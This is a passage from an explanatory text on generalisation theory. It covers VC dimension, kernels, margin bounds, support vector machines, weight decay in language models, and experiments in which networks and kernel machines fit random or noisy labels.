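Points drawn at random from a continuous distribution are in general position for polynomial features with probability one, but structured data may not be. If three of four papayas lie on a straight line, lines can produce only 12 of the 16 labellings, instead of the 14 they can produce for four points in general position. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that points outside general position have fewer separable labellings than the formula gives.

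In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) argue that general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, as real data often do. They divide such data into components and count the dimensions each one spans. The capacity is twice the smallest count. For instance, if every example lies in a three-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional feature space, the capacity is 6, not 200.

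But low-dimensional data can have a high capacity. A curve is one-dimensional, yet if every piece of it twists through all 100 dimensions, its capacity is 200. Feature expansion can create such a curve. If the newcomer measures only softness, x, and expands it into 1, x, x² and so on, the papayas lie on a curve in feature space, and any set of papayas with different softnesses is in general position.

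None of this changes the VC dimension for the feature space as a whole, which depends only on the most favourable set of points. Häberle and Bölcskei contrast the VC dimension with separation capacity, which concerns almost all datasets of a given kind. A classifier may therefore have a large VC dimension and still be unable to fit random labels on the data it encounters.

### Infinite VC dimension

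Kernels make it practical to use far more features than a computer could list. A kernel is a formula that gives the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors (the sum of the products of matching features) without computing the features themselves. One example takes the inner product of the two raw inputs and raises it to the power p. Its features are all the terms of degree exactly p, and Burges shows that there are C(m + p − 1, p) of them when each input has m values. For images of 256 pixels and p = 4, there are 183,181,376 features and the VC dimension is one higher, but calculating the kernel takes only a few hundred operations.

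The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features. Its value for two inputs x and x′ is e^(−‖x−x′‖²/(2σ²)), where ‖x−x′‖ is the distance between them and σ sets the width. With a single input and σ = 1, the features are e^(−x²/2) multiplied by every power of x, each with a suitable constant. (A finite random sample of cosine features, called random Fourier features, can approximate the same kernel.)

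A classifier with this kernel adds up bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples. Burges places the examples much further apart than σ, so each bump is close to zero at every other example. We can then fit any labels by giving each example an upward or downward bump to match its label. This works for any number of examples, so the VC dimension is infinite.

Bumps centred on different points are linearly independent whatever their width σ, so sufficiently large weights can produce any labelling. Burges suggested that restricting σ could control the VC dimension when the data lie in a bounded region, but to limit capacity we also have to restrict the weights or require a margin.

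The VC bound gives no guarantee when d is infinite, but these classifiers can work very well. Burges makes the same point about the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. This rule also has infinite VC dimension, and it makes no training errors unless identical inputs have different labels.

### Parameters and VC dimension can differ

A class can have infinite VC dimension without the infinitely many features of the Gaussian kernel. The sine class from earlier, which labels x by the sign of sin(αx), has only one parameter. Burges shows that it can shatter any number of points if they are placed at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. For any labeling of these points, α is π times the sum of 1 and 10ⁱ for every i such that the ith point should be negative.

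To label the first three points −1, +1, −1, we take α = (1 + 10 + 1,000)π = 1,011π. The values of αx are then 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. Subtracting whole cycles of 2π leaves 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π, whose sines are negative, positive and negative.

The digits of α encode the labels, and the sine function decodes them. The VC dimension is infinite because α can have any number of digits. If we stored α in 32 bits, the class would contain at most 2³² rules and could shatter at most 32 points.

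A model can also have many more parameters than its VC dimension. Several layers of weighted sums with no nonlinear function between them still compute a single weighted sum of the inputs. With ten inputs and an intercept, the VC dimension is at most 11, however many weights the layers contain.

### Features that a network learns

A neural network applies a nonlinear function between its layers. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer is a linear classifier, and the earlier layers are its feature map. If we freeze the earlier layers and train only the last one, the VC dimension is at most one more than the number of features that reach it. Training the earlier layers also changes the feature map, so the hypothesis class then includes the linear classifiers over every feature map those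 layers can represent.

In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) showed that for ReLU networks with W weights (including intercepts) and L layers, the largest possible VC dimension is at most a constant times WL log W and at least another constant times WL log(W/L). For the depths people use in practice, these bounds differ only by a constant factor.

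The upper bound comes from counting labellings, as before. We fix the training inputs and divide the weight space into regions where no unit switches between zero and positive on any of those inputs. Within a region, the network's output on each input is a polynomial in the weights. The number of sign patterns that a set of polynomials can produce grows roughly as the number of polynomials raised to the power of the number of variables.

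Whether a second-layer unit switches depends on the weights in the first two layers, because the first layer's outputs still vary within a region. For a third-layer unit, it depends on three layers of weights, and so on. In a ten-layer network, each first-layer weight is therefore counted ten times in the exponent, and each last-layer weight once. If the weights are spread evenly across the layers, each is counted 5.5 times on average. Bartlett and colleagues infer that weights near the input raise the VC dimension most.

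This increase does not occur in networks whose units output only the sign of their input. Within a region, each layer's outputs are constant, so each weight enters the exponent only once. The VC dimension of these networks is at most of order W log W at any depth, a bound that Zhao also derives.

Bartlett and colleagues prove the lower bound with the same idea as the sine example, constructing a network that stores many labels in the binary digits of each first-layer weight. The input specifies a weight and the position of a digit. The first layer selects the weight, the later layers extract all of its digits in blocks, and the network then outputs the digit at the specified position. The depth limits the network to extracting roughly L log(W/L) digits per weight. The number of weights that store labels is proportional to W, and multiplying the two gives the lower bound.

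A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each, and one output has 11,301 weights. With the hidden layers frozen, the features are fixed and the VC dimension is at most 101. When all the weights are learned, the explicit upper bound from Bartlett and colleagues is about 356,000. If the true value were that high, the network would need about 13 million examples before the VC bound on the gap fell below one half.

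That upper bound may be well above the network's actual VC dimension. But the VC dimension can grow at least in proportion to the number of weights, so a worst-case guarantee for networks of a given size needs more examples than weights, as van Erven (2026) notes in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7*.

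## What regularisation does the theory recommend?

Regularisation is any change to training that favours simpler rules, usually with some increase in training error. VC theory recommends adding a penalty for capacity to each model's training error and choosing the model with the lowest total. If we measure capacity by the number of features, this advice rules out most feature expansions. But we can also measure it by the size of the weights or by the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. By these measures, even a classifier with billions of features can be simple.

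### Choosing a polynomial degree

Vapnik called this procedure structural risk minimisation. Before seeing any data, we arrange the available rules in nested classes, each containing the one before. For example, the class of degree-2 polynomials contains every degree-1 polynomial, since we can give the squares and products zero weight. We then find the rule with the lowest training error in each class, add the VC bound on the gap for that class, and keep the rule with the smallest sum.

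Suppose the newcomer has ten measurements of each of 10,000 papayas and considers degrees 1 to 4. For all four bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each gets a failure probability of 0.05/4, which raises the penalties by less than 0.003. With some invented training errors, the calculation looks like this:

| Degree | Training error | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
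| 2 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The newcomer chooses degree 2, with a guarantee that the test error is at most 0.38. Moving to degree 3 would reduce the training error by 3 percentage points but raise the penalty by 23.

This may well be the wrong choice, because the penalty can be much larger than the actual gap. If the training errors stayed the same with a million papayas, the procedure would still prefer degree 2, by 0.119 to 0.124. But with that much data, even a cubic fitted by least squares to coin-toss labels would have a gap of less than one percentage point. *Model Selection and Error Estimation* notes that criticism of such conservative penalties led researchers to penalties that depend on the data.

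### Fewer features or smaller weights

Limiting the degree removes features. We could instead keep them all and limit the norm of the weights, ‖w‖, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two papayas' feature vectors are a distance t apart, the classifier's outputs for them differ by at most ‖w‖t. A classifier with small weights therefore can't give very different outputs to nearly identical papayas, however many features it has.

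This limit alone does not restrict the labels, because a classifier uses only the sign of its output, and dividing every weight and the intercept by 1,000 leaves that sign unchanged. The limit matters only if we also require the outputs to have a minimum size, such as at least 1 for tasty papayas and at most −1 for the others. A point's distance from the boundary is the size of its output divided by ‖w‖, so a classifier that meets this requirement with a norm of at most B has a margin of at least 1/B. Requiring small weights is then equivalent to requiring a large margin.

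The idea also applies to neural networks. Bartlett (1996) showed in *For valid generalization...* that if a large network has small weights and a small squared error on the training data, its performance on new data depends on the size of the weights rather than their number.

### Why the margin can replace the dimension

Suppose k feature vectors x₁, …, xₖ lie within distance R of the origin, and linear classifiers with boundaries through the origin can produce every labelling of them with a margin of at least γ. We want to know how large k can be.

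Take any labelling y₁, …, yₖ of +1s and −1s, and let w be the weights of a classifier that produces it, scaled so that ‖w‖ = 1. Then yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is the distance of point i from the boundary, which is at least γ. Adding these distances gives

kγ ≤ w·(y₁x₁ + … + yₖxₖ) ≤ ‖y₁x₁ + … + yₖxₖ‖,

because the inner product of a vector with one of norm 1 is never more than the vector's own length.

Now choose the labels by tossing coins. The squared length of the sum consists of the squared lengths of the k vectors, which total at most kR², and cross terms of the form yᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), which average zero. At least one labelling must therefore give a sum no longer than R√k. For that labelling, kγ ≤ R√k, and so

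k ≤ R²/γ².

This limit does not depend on the number of features N. If R = 1 and γ = 0.1, linear classifiers can't shatter more than 100 points with this margin, whether there are 256 features or ten trillion. The limit is exact when there are enough features for R²/γ² vectors of length R to be at right angles to one another. A similar limit holds if the boundary need not pass through the origin, which Burges gives as one more than the smaller of N and R²/γ² (rounded up).

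The same calculation bounds the Rademacher complexity of all weighted sums whose weights have norm at most B. For any coin tosses σ₁, …, σₙ, the best weights point in the direction of σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ, and their score is B/n times the length of that vector. The average length is at most R√n, so the complexity is at most BR/√n.

To turn this into a bound on test error, we replace the error count, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance γ. The slope of the ramp is 1/γ, which multiplies the complexity. For a value of γ chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every linear classifier through the origin satisfies

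test error ≤ (fraction of training examples not correct by at least γ) + 2R/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Bartlett and Mendelson proved bounds of this kind in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (2002). With 10,000 examples, R/γ = 10 and 95% confidence, the last two terms add up to 0.21 for any number of features.

The margin bound is finite for the Gaussian kernel, even though its VC dimension is infinite. All the kernel's feature vectors have length 1, so R = 1. Burges's widely spaced examples, which a Gaussian classifier can label in any way, have feature vectors almost at right angles to one another. The largest margin for n such vectors is about 1/√n, which makes the second term of the bound about 2, too large for the bound to be informative. The margin can be larger if examples with the same label cluster together. The margin bound, unlike the VC bound, can therefore be lower for data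 that are easy to separate than for data that the classifier has memorised.

Adding features can loosen the bound, however, because R is measured in feature space. If we add 1 to the inner product of two inputs and raise the result to the power p, we get a kernel for all polynomial terms up to degree p. An input of length 1 then has a feature vector of length 2^(p/2), or about 11 at degree 7. Raising p improves the bound only if the margin grows faster than the length of the feature vectors.

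### Support vector machines

A support vector machine chooses the separating boundary with the largest margin by minimising ‖w‖² while requiring yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example, where b is the intercept. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) described this as a special case of structural risk minimisation that keeps the training error at zero and minimises the capacity term.

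Cortes and Vapnik extended the method to data that no boundary separates perfectly. Each example may fall short of its required output by some amount ξᵢ, and training minimises ‖w‖² plus a constant C times the sum of these shortfalls (or of their squares). A large C favours fitting the training data over keeping a wide margin. They noted that a small C may give better generalisation even when perfect separation is possible.

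Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (1999), in *Further Results on the Margin Distribution*, showed that the version with squared shortfalls is itself a feature expansion. The expansion adds a private feature for each training example, equal to a fixed nonzero constant for that example and zero for all other inputs. The expanded data are always separable, because the weight on each private feature can correct the output for its example. These features don't affect predictions for new inputs, but their weights add to ‖w‖. Minimising ‖w‖ therefore limits the corrections.

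### Ridge regression and effective degrees of freedom

Ridge regression applies the same idea to least squares. It minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ‖w‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has the smallest squared error of any weight vector whose norm is no larger than its own, so each λ corresponds to some limit B on the norm. In gradient descent, the penalty multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, so neural network researchers call it weight decay.

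We can see its effect by rotating the features so that they are uncorrelated on the training set. Let sⱼ² be the sum of the squared values of the jth rotated feature over the training examples. Ridge multiplies the least-squares weight on that feature by sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ). It hardly changes the weights on features that vary a lot, and it shrinks the others almost to zero. The effective degrees of freedom are the sum of these factors:

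df(λ) = Σⱼ sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ).

With no penalty, this equals the number of independent features (or n, if that is smaller), and it falls towards zero as λ grows.

Suppose that 20 of the 286 rotated cubic features have sⱼ² = 10,000, the other 266 have sⱼ² = 10, and λ = 100. The first 20 contribute 19.8 degrees of freedom (df) and the rest contribute 24.2, for a total of 44. If the labels are coin tosses recorded as +1 or −1, the expected squared error on new labels for the same papayas exceeds the expected training error by 2df/n. With 10,000 papayas, the penalty reduces this excess from 0.057 to 0.009.

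The VC dimension remains 286, because small weights can produce every boundary that large weights can. The VC bound therefore does not reflect this reduction, whereas the norm bound can. Ridge can also remove the peak in test error that often occurs when a model has just enough features to fit its training data exactly. Ridge penalises all squared weights equally, but a penalty can also be larger for high-degree terms than for low-degree ones.

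### Digits in trillions of dimensions

Cortes and Vapnik tested support vector machines on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, with 7,300 training images and 2,000 test images of 16 × 16 pixels. They trained one classifier for each digit and chose the digit whose classifier gave the largest output. The table gives their results for polynomials of degree 1 to 7. The last column is the number of terms, including the constant, calculated as C(m + p, p) with m = 256 pixels and degree p.

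| Degree p | Test error | Support vectors per classifier | Features, as stated in the paper | Terms, from C(256 + p, p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 200 | 256 | 257 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 127 | about 33,000 | 33,153 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 148 | about 10⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁶ |
| 4 | 4.3% | 165 | about 10⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁸ |
| 5 | 4.3% | 175 | about 10¹² | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| 6 | 4.2% | 185 | about 10¹⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 7 | 4.3% | 190 | about 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹³ |

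The paper's feature counts are too high from degree 4 onwards, by a factor of more than 600 at degree 7. The main result still holds, because the correct count grows by a factor of about 5.6 million between degrees 3 and 7 while the test error barely changes. The differences in error between those degrees amount to at most four of the 2,000 test images, so they are not evidence that any one degree is better. A VC bound based on the number of features would already be vacuous at degree 2, where there are more than four features for every training image.

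Support vectors are the training examples that lie on the edge of the margin or fall short of it. Removing any other example and retraining would leave the boundary unchanged, and that example would still be on the correct side. If we left out each example in turn and tested on it, we would therefore make at most one error per support vector, so the expected test error is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by n. Cortes and Vapnik used the observed numbers instead of the expected ones and got an upper estimate of no more than 3% for each single-digit classifier, compared with an actual error of no more than 1.5%.

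On a larger training set of 60,000 images, each with 784 pixels, they trained only a degree-4 machine. It misclassified 1.1% of 10,000 test images, and its classifiers each had about 1,800 support vectors, again about 3% of the training set.

The experiments show that an enormous feature space need not cause overfitting. They are weaker evidence that the wide margin prevented it, because Cortes and Vapnik did not compare the widest-margin boundary with other boundaries that fit the training data equally well in the same feature space.

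### The margin is known only after training

Structural risk minimisation requires us to choose the nested classes before seeing the data. Polynomial classes ordered by degree meet this condition, but "all classifiers that separate this sample with a margin of at least 0.1" does not, because that class depends on the sample. *Margin-based error bound uniform in the margin* describes the same problem for margin bounds, which assume a margin fixed in advance, whereas a support vector machine maximises the margin during training.

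For this reason, Burges thinks the original argument that support vector machines carry out structural risk minimisation is flawed. Another difficulty he raises is that new points may fall inside the margin, where there are no training points, and the classifier has to label them. He could apply the VC bound rigorously to a related family of classifiers, but only by counting every point inside the margin as correctly classified.

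*Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies* (Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues, 1998) repaired the argument by extending the method to classes chosen in response to the data. Hush and Scovel credit this paper and separate work by Bartlett with rigorous margin bounds based on the fat-shattering dimension.

The fat-shattering dimension extends the VC dimension to functions with numerical outputs. A class shatters a set of points at scale γ if we can give each point a threshold so that, however we label the points "high" or "low", some function in the class is at least γ above the threshold at every high point and at least γ below it at every low point. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set the class can shatter at that scale. For weighted sums with norm at most B and feature vectors of length at most R, Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini give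 an upper limit of (BR/γ)². This limit applies to the whole class, which does not depend on the sample.

We can prepare bounds for margins at every scale in advance, then use the observed margin to choose one. For example, we could apply the earlier margin bound at margins of R, R/2, R/4 and so on, with failure probabilities of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on. These probabilities add up to δ, so the bounds all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. A newcomer who observes a margin of R/10 uses the bound for R/16, the next margin down on the list. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the penalty is 0.34, compared with 0.21 for a margin of R/10 chosen in advance. Most of the difference comes from rounding the margin down, so a finer list would reduce it.

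The repaired bound was valid but initially very loose. Herbrich, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor calculated in *Sparsity vs. Large Margins for Linear Classifiers* that even with the largest possible margin, γ = R, it needed 153,892 examples to guarantee an error of 0.29. The bound from the list above needs only about 135.

Later work found the best possible form of the margin bound. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved that if every training example has a margin of at least γ, the test error is at most a constant times

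(R²/(γ²n)) ln(eγ²n/R²) + ln(e/δ)/n.

Their theorem holds for all margins from R/√n to R at once, and covers samples in which some examples have smaller margins. An earlier lower bound shows that, on some distributions, some classifiers have errors this large, up to a constant factor, but it does not show that a support vector machine would choose one.

### The sample size for a given scale

For a class with a known fat-shattering dimension, Alon and colleagues settled in October 2026 how many examples uniform convergence requires. They considered functions with values between −1 and 1 and used γ for the whole gap between high and low, not half of it. If the class has fat-shattering dimension d at scale γ, then a number of examples of order

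(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²

is enough for the sample average of every function to be within γ + ε of its true average, with probability at least 1 − δ.

This is the same order as the optimal sample size for rules with two labels, with the fat-shattering dimension in place of the VC dimension. More data can reduce ε but not necessarily γ, because the dimension at scale γ does not measure how the functions vary at finer scales. Earlier results either allowed an error of several times γ or needed extra logarithmic factors in the sample size. The new theorem avoids both, and Alon and colleagues constructed classes that need at least this order of sample size.

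Weighted sums of bounded norm have a finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale. The norm bound relies on this stronger property to guarantee an error of order ε, with no additional γ, from about (BR/ε)² examples. The new theorem therefore does not replace the older norm bound for support vector machines, but it is useful because it applies to any class, including those whose behaviour we understand at only one scale.

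### Weight decay in language models

Large language models provide a recent test of weight decay, because developers increasingly train them several times on the same text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens (words or pieces of words), with up to 16 passes over the data. They started with a standard formula that predicts a model's loss on new text from its size and the number of training tokens. They then added a term for the harm done by repetition:

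extra loss = P × (passes after the first) × (parameters ÷ distinct tokens).

Increasing weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the fitted coefficient P by about 70%, but it also increased the loss of models trained for only one pass over the data, at every compute budget. Strong decay was therefore worthwhile only with enough compute to repeat the data many times or to train a model that was large for its data.

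With 250 million distinct tokens, the formula put the crossover at about 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Near that budget, two models of the same size, each trained for six passes, had similar perplexities of 22.9 with strong decay and 23.4 with the usual setting. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. At about three times that budget, the perplexities were 20.3 and 23.1, but those models also differed in size and number of passes, because Lovelace and colleagues used the formula to choose both separately for each setting.

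*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also found that the difference between training and validation loss in OLMo-2 models fell steadily as weight decay increased. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that models trained repeatedly on the same data improved as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and that the usual 0.1 did not prevent overfitting.

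These results support capacity control in a broad sense. Stronger weight decay makes a model fit the training data less closely in exchange for a smaller generalisation gap, which is the central trade-off in structural risk minimisation. The ratio of parameters to distinct tokens also resembles the d/n of VC theory. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) likewise found that larger models began to overfit after fewer passes over the data, and that more distinct data delayed overfitting.

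They are not evidence that the norm bounds explain how much these networks overfit. Lovelace and colleagues estimated P from the losses of trained models, not from the norms of their weights. Their formula depends on the number of passes, while a uniform convergence bound covers every rule in the class, however long it takes to reach. The norm is also a poor measure of capacity in networks that rescale their internal signals to a standard size, as most language models do, because multiplying all the weights that feed a rescaling step by 10 leaves the output essentially unchanged. Weight decay can still affect these networks by changing how far each training step moves the weights relative to their size, so part of its benefit may come from its effect on training rather than from a smaller hypothesis class.

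The benefit of weight decay also depends on the training task. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared models with and without weight decay over 96 passes through one billion tokens. Removing weight decay severely worsened the validation loss of ordinary models, which predict each token from the ones before it. It had little effect on diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens and so are trained on a different version of the same text on each pass.

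## What did experiments with random labels and noisy data show?

VC theory gives a generalization guarantee for a model with more parameters than training examples only if something else limits what the model can fit. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether successful image-recognition networks had such a limit. They replaced the labels in standard training sets with random ones and trained the same networks in the same way. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly.

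### Training on random labels

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Zhang and colleagues trained on 50,000 of them and tested on the rest. They used small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two networks that apply the same filters across the whole image, and two plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. Each had at least 24 weights for every training image. These are the results without regularisation:

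| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

All four networks had zero training error on the true labels, so their test error equals the generalisation gap. With ten classes, random guessing gives an error of 90%.

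Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings for the random labels as for the true ones, and training took only a few times longer. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the random share grew. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

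Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + m weights can exactly fit any labels on n distinct examples with m inputs. To construct such a network, we project each example to a single number and sort the examples by that number. We give each example its own ReLU unit, which switches on just below that example's number. Only the first unit is active on the first example, only the first two on the second, and so on. We can therefore set the output weights in order, each one fitting its own example without changing the output on earlier ones. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, cropped to 2,352 inputs each, this takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network.

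### What the comparison rules out

The two Inception runs used the same network, images and training algorithm, but the gap between training and test accuracy was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples has the same value in both runs. To hold for the random labels, that value must be at least about 90 points, so we can't use the bound to conclude that the gap will be small for the true labels.

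The same reasoning applies to several refinements of the VC bound. Rademacher complexity depends on the function class and the images, but not on the images' true labels. The random-label experiment comes close to measuring it directly, since a class that can fit every assignment of binary labels to the images has a complexity of 1. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's condition for a particular distribution, which counts the labellings the class can produce on a typical sample, doesn't depend on the true labels either.

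Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* why the argument fails even if training can reach only a small part of the class. If the reachable rules formed a simple class, the gap between training and test error would be small for random labels too, and the training error would have to be high. Instead it was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to uniform stability, which measures the most that replacing one training example can change the learned rule's loss. This measure depends on the algorithm and ignores the labels.

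Measures that depend on the labels or the learned rule can still distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a network on subsets of CIFAR-10 and computed four measures based on the size of its weights relative to its margin. All four were higher with random labels than with true ones, and the difference grew with the number of images. Some later bounds also distinguish the two cases.

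### The VC bound for one of these networks

The VC dimension applies to rules with two labels, so suppose the small Inception network classifies images only as animals or vehicles. We don't know its exact VC dimension, but the largest possible value for ReLU networks grows faster than the number of weights. If we set d equal to the number of weights, about 1.65 million, then d/n is 33 and the rough penalty √(d/n) is 5.7, although the gap between training and test error can't exceed 1.

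The full bound is somewhat lower, because no class can produce more than 2ⁿ labellings of n images. With that limit, the coin-toss version of the bound is 1.18 and the standard VC bound is 3.3. It would take about 61 million images for the coin-toss version to fall below one half, and about 1.2 billion for it to reach the 14 points that Zhang and colleagues observed on the ten-class task.

The bound would be vacuous here even for a much smaller model. A linear classifier on the 2,352 raw inputs has a VC dimension of 2,353. With 50,000 images, it has 21 examples for every weight, but its bound is still 0.62.

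These results are consistent with VC theory, because the gap between training and test error can be small even when the bound is large. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) concludes only that generalisation should fail for such large networks "at least for certain distributions". Photographs with random labels are one such distribution, and the networks did fail to generalise on them. But the experiments refuted a prediction that people often drew from the theory, that a model able to fit anything would overfit real data.

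### Switching off the regularisers

If the class is not simple, regularisation might explain the small gap. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks without regularisation. The small Inception network had a test error of 11.0% on CIFAR-10 with weight decay and random cropping of the training images, and 14.3% without either. They concluded that regularisation helps but is unlikely to be the fundamental reason that networks generalise.

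The ImageNet results support this less clearly. Removing all the regularisers raised the test error from 22% to 40% and the gap between training and test error from 14 to 40 percentage points. The network still did far better than random guessing, which is wrong 99.9% of the time, but a gap of 40 points is overfitting in the usual sense. Most of the benefit of regularisation came from data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images. When it was the only regulariser, the test error was 27%.

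Regularisation also did little to stop the networks from fitting noise. With weight decay and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, the ImageNet network still learned 91% of the random labels. With weight decay, however, the small AlexNet failed to converge on random labels.

### Exact fits with fixed features

Zhang and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear models with fixed feature maps. They computed the kernel for every pair of training images and solved a linear system with one equation per image, so that the model's outputs matched the labels exactly. When there are more features than examples, many sets of weights fit exactly, and this method gives the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution.

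On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the exact fit had a test error of 1.2%, and adding a penalty on the weights did not improve it. On CIFAR-10, an exact fit with a Gaussian kernel applied to the pixels had a test error of 46%. Passing the images through 32,000 random, untrained filters before fitting reduced the error to 17%, and adding a penalty on the weights reduced it to 15%. The 17% error was within three percentage points of the unregularised Inception network's error.

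The norm of the weights did not explain these results. Applying a wavelet transform to the MNIST images, which picks out edges and textures, halved the test error to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. If we treat each figure as the norm of a single classifier whose feature vectors have length 1, the main term of the earlier margin bound rises from 1.8 to 3.2. Both values are vacuous, and the model with the lower test error has the higher one. The norm was more useful for comparing classifiers that use the same feature map. Zhang and colleagues note that we can easily construct exact fits that generalise badly, for example by forcing the model to fit random labels on the test images as well, and that these fits have much larger norms than the minimum.

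### Kernel machines on noisy labels

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, studied exact kernel fits more systematically. They used six datasets of images, speech and text, and two kernels, the Gaussian and the Laplacian, e^(−‖x−x′‖/σ), which has a sharp peak where the Gaussian is smooth. For each combination, they compared the exact fit with models trained for up to 20 passes over the data. The exact fit's test error was within one percentage point of the lowest among these models in 11 of the 12 combinations, and 2.6 points higher in the other.

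Classical bounds can explain an exact fit if the true labels follow a clear rule, so Belkin and colleagues also added noise. If we replace 10% of MNIST labels with random digits, about 9% of all labels become wrong, because one random digit in ten is right by chance. We can't then expect any classifier to have a test error much below 9% on labels with the same noise. The table compares the exact Gaussian fit with the nearest-neighbour rule, which also fits every training label.

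| Training images | Gaussian, no added noise | Gaussian, 10% random labels | Nearest neighbour, no added noise | Nearest neighbour, 10% random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.4% | 21.0% | 14.6% | 28.9% |
| 3,000 | 4.1% | 14.0% | 7.7% | 22.8% |
| 15,000 | 2.1% | 12.2% | 4.6% | 21.2% |

With 15,000 images, the noise raised the Gaussian fit's test error by about 10 percentage points, only slightly more than the unavoidable 9. It raised the nearest-neighbour error by almost 17 points, because that rule gives each new image the label of the closest training image, even when that label is wrong. The harm from fitting noise exactly therefore depends on how the model behaves between the training examples.

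How easily a kernel fit noise was also a poor guide to its test error. Fitting random MNIST labels took 7 passes over the data with a Laplacian kernel and 873 with a Gaussian kernel, compared with 4 and 20 for the true labels. But when the two kernels fit the true labels exactly, their test errors were similar, at 1.6% for the Laplacian and 1.2% for the Gaussian.

### Why norm bounds do not help with noise

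The margin bound for kernels grows in proportion to the norm of the weights and shrinks as 1/√n. Belkin and colleagues proved that when the labels are noisy, the norm of an exact fit with a Gaussian kernel eventually grows too fast for such bounds. With high probability, it is at least

a·e^(b·n^(1/m)),

where m is the number of raw inputs and a and b are positive constants.

The proof uses uniform convergence to bound the norm from below. At a fixed scale, the fat-shattering dimension of the functions with norm at most B grows no faster than (ln B)^m. If this is small compared with n, every function's training loss must be close to its expected loss. Noise keeps the expected loss above zero, so none of these functions can fit the sample exactly. An exact fit therefore needs (ln B)^m to be at least proportional to n, and solving for B gives the formula. The theorem also covers functions that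 merely classify every training example correctly, if their outputs exceed some fixed size on a fixed share of the examples.

With two inputs, the exponent grows as √n, and a bound proportional to the norm soon becomes useless. But the growth is much slower with many inputs. For the 784 pixels of MNIST, n^(1/784) is 1.008 with 500 images and 1.014 with 60,000, so the formula alone does not imply a large increase over that range. (The images may effectively occupy far fewer dimensions, which would make the growth faster.)

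Measurements provide better evidence at these sample sizes. Belkin and colleagues created data with 50 inputs, only one of which carried information about the label. Adding 1% label noise increased the norm more than tenfold, but the test error was only about 1%, the lowest possible with that much noise. The norm also grew quickly with more data. On MNIST, 1% noise again raised the norm significantly but the test error only slightly.

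Noise also limits how small any bound on the gap can be. If a fraction q of labels is unpredictable, an exact fit has a training error of zero and a test error of at least q, so its gap is at least q however much data we collect. A bound of 10% would still be very informative if the noise were 9%, so Sterkenburg and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that bounds on the gap must be vacuous in this situation. But more noise leaves less room for a useful bound. With 80% of MNIST labels replaced, the lowest possible error is about 72% and random guessing gives 90%, so a useful bound must fall between them. The exact fits still performed well above chance at that level, but Belkin and colleagues knew of no bound tight enough to show it.

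### Wider networks

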